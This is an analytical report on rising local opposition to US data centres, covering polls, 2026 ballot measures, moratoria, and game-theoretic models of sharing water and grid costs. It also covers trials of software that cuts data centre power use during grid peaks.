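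The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* put opposition to new local data centres at only 49% in a national survey in February and March. That is 22 points below Gallup's figure, a gap too large to be sampling error. Gallup's wording may explain part of it, because the question mentions AI and offers no neutral answer, so anyone who leans slightly against counts as an opponent.

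Pew's questions make it easier to give a neutral or unsure answer. In January, 30% of adults told Pew that data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby, but 39% answered "neither good nor bad" or "not sure", and about a quarter had not heard of data centres or gave no answer. A 2025 survey by Airedale, which sells cooling equipment to data centres, got a favourable result by asking what effect people expected on their community. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) reports that 45% expected a positive effect and 19% a negative one.

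Company commitments can also change how people answer polls. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October poll in which support for statewide moratoria softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. Poll respondents can assume that a company will keep its promises, but a town has to get them into a contract, and Tucson lost the chance to do so when it refused to annex the Project Blue site.

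Changes over time are more reliable than any single level of opposition, provided the pollster keeps its question the same. Annenberg's figure rose from 49% to 61% by the summer. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's finding that strong support for a local data centre fell from 13% to 4% in the year to August 2026, when 75% of 2,045 registered voters were opposed. Answers to Pew's questions also became more negative on every subject. The last column gives the favourable answers in January, from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026).

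| Effect on | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, August | Mostly good, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 23% |

Few people say they know much about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). In January, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* (2026). This may be because learning about data centres turns people against them, or because people who already have a dispute nearby follow the news more closely.

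### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Bonatesta (2026) classifies the measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
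| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or permission for particular sites | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
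| Extra review of large developments (Harwood) | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. More than half were in Ohio, and four of those concerned sites in the town of Wilmington. Other trackers use different criteria. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, again with Harwood as the only exception. Unsure voters often vote no, which might explain some of the 13 defeats of measures that favoured data centres, but not why 27 restrictions passed.

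Some measures set numerical limits on land, power or water use. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that needs more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four other Ohio communities banned data centres above 25 MW. AEP Ohio's special tariff also starts at 25 MW. But a limit in megawatts does not account for cooling water, which can range from none at one campus to millions of gallons on a hot day at another.

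Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital is already building there. The mayor said it could have affected other businesses too and cost too much for a small city. Supporters blamed its defeat on the campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). The result is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's voters want more data centres.

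The other 40 results are also a poor guide to the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Organisers have to collect signatures, which is easiest where many people already object, and some places don't let citizens force a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents gathered enough signatures for a referendum, but the state's supreme court stopped the vote (Kubersky, 2026, *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers*).

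Still, views in Ohio's towns may have been close to those in the rest of the state. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, Trapnell notes. All six local votes held earlier in 2026 also went against data centres. Further votes were due in December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

### Projects blocked and projects delayed

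Data Center Watch, a project of the AI research firm 10a Labs, produces the best-known count of disrupted projects. It calls its work nonpartisan. It sells detailed reports and publishes free updates on the "political risks" to data centres, so its intended readers probably include developers and investors.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matches its total for all of 2025. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

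The next quarter was quieter. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the number of groups barely grew, to 843, and Data Center Watch counted 45 disrupted projects worth $68 billion. Those 45 still amounted to more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter. The two quarters' counts can't safely be added together, because opponents might delay a project in March and block it in May.

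The Next Web reported in its headline that opponents "blocked" the full $130 billion, but the total includes delays, and the public summary doesn't give separate figures. A delay can cost a developer much less than the project's announced value. If a lawsuit stops work for a year after a developer has spent $1 billion of a planned $2 billion, and the developer could have earned 8% on that money elsewhere, the delay costs it about $80 million, yet a count by announced value includes the full $2 billion. If a town blocks the campus and the developer builds it in the next county, the town loses the tax revenue but the industry loses little capacity. Project Blue appeared to be blocked when Tucson's council refused to annex its site in August 2025, but it is now under construction.

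Announced values also include later phases that a developer may never build. When AEP Ohio began requiring a financial commitment, requests for power fell by more than half, so some projects that opponents blocked would probably have failed anyway.

It is also hard to tell why a developer withdrew a project. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, which the developer withdrew after protests and petitions. The developer cited zoning changes that had delayed construction. The protests may have contributed, so people compiling a tracker have to decide whether to count the project as blocked. They also cannot count projects that developers never announced because they expected opposition.

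### Moratoria

A moratorium stops new permits for a fixed time, usually while officials write rules. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide one, for data centres drawing 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Next Web reports that she said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support. She did sign a separate law that bars data centres from state tax incentives. In November, Maine voters approved three local moratoria of six months each.

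In July, New York became the first state to halt new large data centres, for up to a year. Texas has also paused permits for large ones, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Data Center Watch found statewide moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026, while the policy tracker MultiState found bills in 11, proposing pauses of three months to four years.

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some governments now act before any developer applies, and cites a temporary pause in Cleveland. An early pause gives a town time to measure its spare capacity before anyone has a contract, whereas a late one may not cover the project that prompted it, as happened in Pima County.

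### What people discuss on Reddit

Koyama and colleagues analysed 798 posts on the discussion site Reddit, with 102,328 comments, from more than a decade to find out what opponents object to. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for labelling each post as for, against or neither. An AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, then applied the rules to every post. On a test set of 300 posts, the model's agreement with the two reviewers averaged 0.656 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.786.

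The model labelled 31% of posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and 57% as neither. Posts against them drew 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour, though a comment under a hostile post may itself be friendly. A clustering program then sorted the hostile posts by theme:

- use of scarce resources such as water and electricity: 42.8%
- local resistance, siting and secrecy: 34.2%
- political opposition, such as calls for a national pause: 12.8%
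- political and corporate accountability, including who pays: 8.2%

The labelling rules partly produced this result. They counted a post as "against" if it raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health, or if it reported news of a rejected data centre. The program also clustered the model's short explanations of its labels, not the posts themselves, so the themes may reflect the rules the model was following. Support is even harder to measure, because the researchers kept only 12 of the 96 posts labelled as favourable for their themes. The rest were mislabelled or had no clear theme.

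Reddit users don't represent the people who live near data centres, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge, and the sample includes posts about Canada and Europe. The share of posts on a subject also doesn't reliably show how much attention it gets. Political opposition was one of the smaller themes, but posts about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause drew the most engagement. The study is more useful as a list of objections than as a measure of how common each one is.

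### Local burden and other reasons for opposition

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 18% named water use, 18% energy use and 15% higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Those figures add up to 51%, so about half of opponents or more named none of the three. Some of them may have had pollution or other environmental harm in mind.

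Noise, land and secrecy recur in local accounts. The leader of the Harwood campaign worried about noise near an elementary school. Harwood residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, and the mayor had already signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. In Frederick County, an activist told Kubersky that she accepted data centres "in the right place" but not on prime farmland. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that Republican opponents cite transparency, property values and the changing identity of their area, as well as utility rates.

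Dislike of AI probably adds to opposition, but it doesn't easily explain the recent rise. Annenberg found that views of AI held steady while opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points. The largest increase in Pew's survey was in the share who thought data centres were bad for nearby residents' quality of life, which could include many concerns, such as noise and traffic.

In some places, residents have started campaigns after only a rumour of a data centre. They could not have been responding to a measured demand for water or power, though they had good reason to organise before their town signed anything. To test how closely opposition follows the strain on local supplies, researchers would need to compare votes or poll answers with the spare capacity of each local water system and substation. National polls don't collect data on that capacity.

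## Models of the conflict as a game over shared capacity

Whether a town should accept a data centre depends partly on what others do. For instance, if one firm has already claimed the spare water, a second firm's campus may require a new treatment plant. A game-theoretic model treats each party as a player and assigns it a payoff for every combination of choices. The three games below use invented payoffs, in millions of dollars. They can show why a rule leads to waste or stalemate, but not how much any real town would gain.

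### What the parties share

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) studies how farmers, herders and fishers manage shared resources. It defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people from using it is costly, though not impossible. Ostrom separates the system, such as an irrigation canal, from the units people take out of it, such as cubic metres of water. Two farmers can share a canal, but they can't both use the same cubic metre. Each is tempted to take too much, and to leave repairs to others because a repaired canal benefits everyone who uses it.

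Elinor Ostrom's examples of common-pool resources include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, so being man-made doesn't disqualify a waterworks or a grid. But according to *Introduction to Volume 2*, an overview of this research, she and Vincent Ostrom in 1977 reserved the term for goods that users compete for and from which exclusion is impossible or very costly. A water utility can refuse a connection at little cost, as Tucson did, so water and the grid, taken as a whole, are poor examples of common-pool resources.

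Peak headroom fits better, especially on the grid. A megawatt that one customer uses at the peak is unavailable to others, and an electric utility can seldom refuse a customer permanently. In West London, data centres along the M4 motorway contributed to severe grid constraints in three boroughs, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A water utility also finds it hard to protect headroom once it has signed contracts promising it.

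The pool of shared costs best fits the model of a common-pool resource. A company draws on the pool when its demand requires spending that others help pay for. When PJM spreads the cost of a regional transmission line, households in Maryland can neither keep a Virginia data centre campus out of the pool nor leave it themselves.

These parties have some interests in common. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) uses the term "mixed-motive game" for situations between pure conflict and pure partnership. The players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. For example, a town and a developer may both prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about the price.

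### Two firms choose their cooling

Suppose two firms plan campuses in the same town. Evaporative cooling costs a firm 1 and dry cooling costs it 4. The waterworks can supply only one campus that uses evaporative cooling. If both use it, the town needs to expand the waterworks, which costs 8.

| Choices | Cost to each firm if each pays a quarter of the expansion | Cost to each firm if each pays half | Total cost to everyone |
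|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaporate | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One evaporates, one uses dry cooling | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| Both use dry cooling | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

When each firm pays a quarter, evaporating costs it 3 instead of 4 if the other firm also evaporates, and 1 instead of 4 if the other does not. Both firms therefore evaporate, and the town's other customers pay the remaining 4. The total cost is 10, twice the lowest possible total.

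When each firm pays half the cost of the expansion, a firm that expects its rival to use evaporative cooling will choose dry cooling, which costs it 4 instead of 5. One campus then uses evaporative cooling, the other uses dry cooling, and the total cost falls to 5. Firms make this choice only if each one's share of the expansion cost exceeds 37.5%, or 75% for the two together. If a utility charged them 70% between them, both campuses would still use evaporative cooling, and the utility would have to cover the other 30%.

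The half-each rule leaves the firms in conflict over which of them gets the water, since one pays 1 and the other 4. If they choose simultaneously without communicating, the only solution that treats them alike is for each to use evaporative cooling with probability three quarters. Evaporative cooling then costs a firm 4 on average, the same as dry cooling. The expected total cost is 8, so the firms lose all the savings they could have made by coordinating.

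There are several ways to settle who evaporates:

- The utility can serve whoever signs first, as Ireland in effect did with grid capacity around Dublin.
- The firm that evaporates can pay the other 1.5, so that each bears 2.5.
- The utility can auction the allocation. Each firm would pay up to 3 for it, so with close bidding the town would collect almost 3 and both firms would end up with costs of about 4.

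All three bring the total cost down to 5, but only the auction gives the town much of the value of its headroom. Ostrom describes a precedent in Alicante, Spain, where farmers buy irrigation water at a Sunday auction. A dam dating from 1594 stores the water, and the farmers learn the water level before they bid, so they know roughly how much an hour of flow will deliver. In nearby systems without storage, water is tied to the land and farmers mostly take turns. A town would similarly need to know how much its works can deliver on the hottest day and how much each campus would draw. Han and colleagues recommend that data centres report their peak use.

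The best outcome also depends on the grid, because other electricity customers may pay part of the cost of powering dry cooling. If each campus with dry cooling costs those customers more than 5, the expansion has the lowest total cost for the region. A water utility that charged each firm half the cost of the expansion would then save its customers money but raise the region's total cost.

### Two towns compete for one campus

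Now suppose one developer will build a data centre campus in one of two towns. The campus would pay its host 10 in tax, or 8 with an abatement, and would cost the host 3 in services and disruption. If only one town offers the abatement, it wins the campus. If their offers are equal, each has an even chance.

| A town's average gain | The other town refuses | The other town offers |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses an abatement | 3.5 | 0 |
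| It offers an abatement | 5 | 2.5 |

Each town does better by offering the abatement, whatever the other town does, so both offer it and each gains 2.5 on average, compared with 3.5 if both had refused. The campus is built either way, and the abatement only moves 2 from the host town to the developer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all chosen otherwise.

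Two towns that expected to compete for campuses repeatedly might keep a pact to refuse abatements. A town that broke the pact would gain 1.5 now (5 instead of 3.5) but lose 1 in every later contest if the other town then always offered abatements. The pact holds if each town values the next contest at least 60% as much as the present one. Ostrom makes a similar point about shared resources: the less people care about the future, the closer their situation is to a dilemma played only once. A county that expects only one giant campus in a generation has little reason to refuse abatements.

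A town may also misjudge the costs. If hosting actually costs 9, a town that collects the full 10 still gains 1, but one that granted the abatement loses 1. Open bidding makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose three towns estimate the cost at 1, 2 and 6, which averages out to the true cost of 3, and each is willing to cut its tax as far as its own estimate. The town that guessed 1 wins with a tax just under 2, and loses about 1. Economists call this the winner's curse. An independent cost estimate shared by all three towns would remove it, but the incentive to offer abatements would remain.

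The game assumes that the developer needs one of the two towns and chooses between them based on what they offer. If only one site has power available, its town could refuse to offer anything and still get the campus.

A higher level of government can change the incentives. A state could forbid local abatements, although states also compete with one another. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. A federal tax on data centres would apply in every town and state, but on its own it wouldn't stop them from offering abatements on local taxes.

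### Dividing the cost of a shared network

The third game is about how to divide the savings from sharing a system. Existing users need 1,000 MW and could supply themselves for 100. A data centre needs 500 MW and would pay 150 to supply itself, because it would need new equipment and its own backup. A joint system costs 190, so sharing saves 60.

| Rule | Existing users pay | Data centre pays |
|---|---|---|
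| Each supplies itself | 100 | 150 |
| Equal charge per megawatt | 126.7 | 63.3 |
| Data centre pays only the cost it adds | 100 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 70 | 120 |

Existing users would reject equal charges if they could, because they would pay 26.7 more than they would on their own. The data centre adds 90 to the cost but pays only 63.3. Under the average-cost condition, existing users lose because the data centre costs more per megawatt to serve than they do.

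The Shapley value is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it as a player's expected contribution to a group that forms in random order. In a cost problem, the calculation works like this:

- If existing users come first, they add 100 and the data centre adds 90.
- If the data centre comes first, it adds 150 and existing users add 40.
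- The averages are 70 for existing users and 120 for the data centre.

Each side saves 30 compared with supplying itself. The calculation is an imperfect guide for regulators because the existing users did come first. A utility commission that follows cost causation strictly might charge the data centre 90 and leave other bills unchanged. Any charge between 90 and 150 leaves neither side worse off than it would be alone, and the Shapley value is the midpoint of that range.

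With more than two users, a fair division also has to satisfy groups of them. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, consider three hypothetical towns that could build separate waterworks for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million, or a joint one for $10.6 million. The largest town would pay about $7.1 million if they divided the joint cost by population and $7.4 million if they divided it by water use, both more than it would pay alone. Under the Shapley value, the towns would pay about $6.0 million, $3.5 million and $1.0 million. The second town saves the most because it lies between the other two, which would gain nothing from a joint facility without it.

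Sometimes no way of dividing the bill will keep all the parties together. If the joint waterworks cost $12 million, the three towns would save $0.2 million in total, but the two larger towns could save $0.4 million by leaving the third out.

Eriksen and Kazempour (2026), in *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, found the same problem with flat charges in Danish data from 2024. A supplier served 19 electricity consumers and paid a penalty when their actual use differed from the forecast and worsened the grid's imbalance. Pooling the consumers reduced the total penalty by 10%, because some forecast errors cancelled out. But charging them all the same rate per unit of electricity left some paying more than twice what they would have paid alone. The Shapley value and five other game-theoretic rules divided the penalty so that no group of consumers had a reason to leave the pool.

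Even a stable division may not be worth negotiating. In *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026) modelled three data centre operators who share a solar plant and proved that a stable division always exists in their model. In the case with a subsidy, though, cooperating raised the operators' combined gain over 20 years by only about $11,000, from $30.102 million to $30.113 million, and legal fees could easily exceed that. The increase was small because the rises and falls in the operators' demand offset each other only mildly.

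The Shapley value also becomes hard to calculate for many users, because every group they could form needs its own cost estimate. Ten users can form about a thousand groups, and 20 can form about a million. Park, Kwag and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities*, reduce the work by treating users in similar positions on the network as one. A regulator could similarly group users into a few classes, such as households, factories and data centres. The cost estimates for hypothetical groups would still be open to dispute, since nobody has built a grid for Virginia's data centres alone.

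A household can't leave the grid as easily as a town can leave a joint waterworks. Existing users may therefore keep paying 126.7, even though they would reject it in a free negotiation. Young and colleagues argue that charging each group at least the cost it adds is fair even when cooperation is compulsory. Regulators can do this by accounting for a newcomer's costs separately. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes special tariffs that keep the added costs of very large loads in a separate "bucket" from the older network's costs.

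### Bargaining with a firm that has other sites

The data centre's alternatives determine how much of the saving it has to share. Suppose the company in the last example finds another region where it could get the same power for 110 instead of 150. It will now pay no more than 110, and the Shapley value becomes 100 for the data centre and 90 for existing users. The existing users' saving falls from 30 to 10, although nothing about the local grid has changed. If the other region offered the power for less than 90, no deal would benefit both.

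Shapley uses a game with gloves to show how alternatives affect what each player gets. Each player holds a left or a right glove. A pair is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the holder of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. With eight right gloves, the holder of the left glove gets about 89 cents. A developer choosing among eight equally good towns is in the position of the left-glove holder. When two developers compete for the only site with available power, the town has the scarce glove. Shapley also notes that players on the side with more gloves can raise their price if some of them withdraw, which is roughly what towns would do by agreeing not to host.

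Refusing a data centre would also mean a loss for the town, so the threat to refuse works only if the developer believes it. Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain power by giving up the freedom to concede. He cites a former English law that severely punished anyone who paid off pirates raiding the coast. Because people could not legally pay, pirates had less reason to threaten them.

Suppose a firm values a campus at 20 in one town and 12 at its next-best site, and hosting it costs the town 3. The firm would pay up to 8, and the town would benefit from anything above 3. If a local law forbids the council to accept less than 7, the firm's best choice is to pay 7. But if the next-best site is worth 15, the firm will pay no more than 5, and the law blocks a deal that would have benefited both. A town therefore needs a good estimate of the firm's alternatives before it sets such a minimum.

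Grove City's rule requiring a public vote on large projects can work as this kind of commitment, because the council can truthfully say it can't approve a poor offer on its own. A credible refusal helps a town less when it controls only part of what the project needs. Tucson firmly refused Project Blue, but its developers still found power and private wells.

Developers can also gain by committing to long-term payments. Once a utility has built a line, it can't move it, so the customer could later ask for better terms or leave. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes distrust on both sides. Utilities can't justify transmission for a customer who "may change its mind in two quarters", and operators won't invest in equipment that helps the grid without predictable payment. One remedy is a long-term minimum bill, as in Ohio and Tucson. According to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power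 Systems*, such commitments often last 10 to 20 years. The developer can no longer leave cheaply, but in return it gets a connection the utility might otherwise refuse or delay.

### Ostrom's conditions for lasting shared management

Users can also manage a shared resource through their own rules, rather than relying on contracts or regulators. Ostrom looked at mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines that had survived for generations. Their rules differed, but she found eight conditions behind their success, the last of which applies to larger systems. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that every condition was necessary. She had also chosen these systems because they lasted, so they can't show how often a group meets the conditions and still fails.

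| Condition | Closest match in the data centre disputes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | A city utility knows which customers its mains serve | Project Blue's wells are outside Tucson's control |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contribution | Ireland requires new data centres to bring generation or storage to match their demand | PJM spreads half the cost of large regional lines across its whole territory |
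| Most users can help change the rules | Local votes on data centres in ten US states | Maryland customers have no vote on campuses in Virginia |
| Monitors who answer to the users | The Dalles now releases Google's yearly water use | Few operators publish their peak use |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Tucson's draft terms included penalties for exceeding water caps | The city never signed them |
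| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | State advocates can take complaints to FERC | No ruling had surfaced by December in a lawsuit that Project Blue's opponents filed in January |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | Grove City residents vote on large projects | Maryland's supreme court stopped a referendum in Frederick County |
| Layers of management that fit together | Towns, states and regional grid operators each manage a part | Water and power authorities rarely plan together |

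The closest matches are mostly within one town or one country, and several of the gaps appear where a cost falls on the other side of a border. This suggests that local management could work for a town's spare water capacity but is poorly suited to regional power lines.

In the Philippines, nine irrigation groups share a brush dam that the river destroys every year, sometimes three or four times. The three groups that supply 48% of the labour and materials receive 55% of the water, and the three that supply 22% receive 20%. An engineer could raise the harvest by moving water downstream, but no farmer in a survey complained that the division was unfair. A data centre that paid for capacity in proportion to its reserved peak would follow a similar rule. Ostrom attributes part of these systems' success to rules made for each place, so copying one town's limits elsewhere might work less well.

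*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same condition to computing. It treats software that moves flexible work to hours with cleaner electricity as a rule of this kind, since it matches use to the state of the grid. But if the company alone writes and checks the software, the arrangement fails two of the other conditions, because other users have no say and no monitors answer to them.

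### Where the models fit badly

None of the lasting groups Ostrom studied had members who differed greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. A small town and a company planning to spend billions differ in all three. Penalties that restrain a farmer may have no effect on such a company. *From Barrier to Bridge* compares the few thousand dollars a data centre might earn by cutting demand in a grid emergency with the cost of delaying an AI model expected to bring in billions.

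Large customers can also affect prices. Ostrom limited her analysis to users without market power whose actions had little effect on outsiders. Much research on flexible data centres similarly treats them as too small to affect the price of electricity. *Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (2026) instead models a consumer that chooses its demand first, knowing how the grid operator will respond. Such a consumer may time its use to lower its own bill in ways that don't minimise the system's cost.

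The players also differ in how easily they can leave. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with trawler owners, who can move on. A data centre is harder to move than a trawler, but the company can put its next generation of servers elsewhere, so residents have more reason than the company to worry about the aquifer's condition in 30 years.

The games also treat each town as one player with one government above it. In practice, a county may approve a project that the city refuses, and a host can gain while its state loses. In the tax game, a host that grants the abatement gains 5. If the state also gives up 6 in sales tax it would otherwise have collected, the state as a whole loses 1, but the host still has an incentive to grant the abatement.

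Three large utilities on the Potomac River serve the Washington, DC, area, and each can judge that it has enough capacity. Akinade and colleagues cite the basin's baseline projection, in which peak-day consumption passes 80 million gallons per day (MGD) by 2050, compared with about 15 MGD for data centres today. A model of one utility and one campus would miss that basin-wide total.

The payoffs are the hardest part to defend. Shapley states that using one number for a group's worth assumes its members measure gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely. Money roughly meets that condition, but clean air in Boxtown, quiet near a school and cold water for salmon do not. Even within one town, the tax revenue may go to everybody while the noise reaches 50 houses, so a payoff of 5 for "the town" can include families who lose badly.

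For such cases, Shapley suggests introducing hypothetical exchange rates between the players' scales. Somebody then has to put a dollar value on a year of bad air, and that choice may determine the result in advance. It is often more useful to work backwards and calculate how large the omitted harms must be to change the decision. In the tax game, a town that has granted the abatement should still refuse the campus if it values those harms at more than 5. A council can debate whether they are that large without claiming to know their exact value.

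## Trials and simulations of automated power and water management

Grids and waterworks run short in only a small number of hours each year. If a data centre uses less power in those hours, a utility can connect it with fewer new plants and lines. Software can now make these cuts automatically, but it accounts only for the losses included in its objective, which can omit losses to some of the people affected.

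### How software reduces demand

A data centre can lower what it takes from the grid in several ways:

- **Slow the chips.** Software caps the power each chip may draw. A mild cap costs little speed and a tight one costs much more.
- **Pause jobs.** A training run saves its progress at checkpoints, so it can stop and resume later.
- **Move work.** A data centre elsewhere answers users' requests.
- **Use its own power.** Batteries or generators take over while the computing continues.
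- **Change the cooling.** Evaporating water replaces some of the work of fans and chillers.

Companies now market this ability as a way to get connected sooner. Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software firm Emerald AI formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote it, according to Parker's *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (2026).

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in Phoenix. The rough outline below of how a planned cut works uses the numbers two Arizona utilities set for that trial.

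1. The utility sends a signal that gives the notice period, the size of the cut (25%), its length (three hours) and how fast power must fall and rise.
2. The software predicts how much power each job would save if it ran slower or stopped, and how much work it would lose.
3. It picks a combination that reaches the target without breaking the limits promised to each job's owner.
4. Power falls over 15 minutes. The software keeps checking the readings and adjusts as jobs start and finish.
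5. The data centre holds the lower level for three hours.
6. Power returns over 15 minutes and stays below its earlier level. Without this last rule, all the delayed work could restart together and create a new peak.

### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI ran a trial in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre. Its software cut power by 25% for three hours on two days, when demand peaked at the two local utilities. Colangelo and colleagues also ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs in total, and report that every job stayed within its limits.

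The researchers sorted jobs into tiers that could lose 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of their average output during an event. Averaged across machines, the four mixes of jobs could lose between 25% and 37.5% of their output. A 25% power cut usually reduces output by less than 25%, so the software had room to spare in every mix. A data centre that mostly answers live requests would have much less room, and the trial did not test power cuts on such jobs.

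The chips could draw only about 100 kilowatts (kW) together, so the cut was about 25 kW. The software also had data on the jobs in advance, because the team had measured how each one responded to lower power.

### Later trials

In a London trial in December 2025, jobs started and finished at random, and the software had no schedule. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) describes 22 events sent to a 130 kW cluster over five days, some without warning. In one, which imitated a 2019 lightning strike that cut off 1.1 million British customers, the cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds. In another test, it made a 40% cut in about a minute. It also held a 10% cut for more than ten hours, during which the most important jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed.

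The cluster met every one of its more than 200 power targets. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes these as more than 200 simulated "grid events", but they were separate targets within 22 events. According to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, the operator had taken the cluster out of normal production for the test, so no paying customer's work could be disrupted.

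Live requests are harder to delay, but a data centre can send them elsewhere. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) limited the power of a 60 kW cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours and shifted about 10% of requests to a twin cluster in Chicago. The average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn, which a user would hardly notice. A benchmarking program generated the requests.

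Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW. Both cities are in PJM's territory, so a shift like this can relieve an overloaded line in Virginia but does less to reduce PJM's total peak. Customers in northern Illinois would also take on some of the demand that Virginia avoided.

These trials show that the control method works on a small scale, but on a whole campus, software must also coordinate the chips with cooling plants and electrical equipment. Most of the people who wrote up the Phoenix and London results work for Emerald AI, which sells the software and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*). The utilities helped set the tests, which makes the results more credible.

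The planned test at that scale is Aurora, a 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. Its partners intended to bring it online in late 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### How much new load could the grid take?

The case for flexible data centres rests heavily on a study from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much constant new demand existing US grids could serve if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the peak planners had prepared for. They studied 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand.

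For each area, let *D* be existing demand in a given hour, *P* the planned peak and *L* the new load. In any hour when *D* + *L* exceeds *P*, the new load has to cut its use by the difference. The curtailment rate is the total of these cuts over a year divided by the energy the new load could have used in that year. The researchers raised *L* until the rate reached a chosen limit. The yearly hours in the table come from Utility Dive, and the average depth is calculated from the other figures.

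| Limit on yearly curtailment | New load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 26% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 25% |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 24% |

The average cut of about a quarter appears to match the Phoenix result, but in slightly more than a tenth of the hours with cuts, the new load would have to give up over half its power. At the 0.25% limit, that is about nine hours a year, probably when the grid is under most stress. None of the trials included a cut that deep. Boston University researchers have modelled AI work as 18 to 55% flexible, according to Construction Dive, so most data centres would need batteries or generators for those hours. Norris and colleagues count on-site generators as flexibility.

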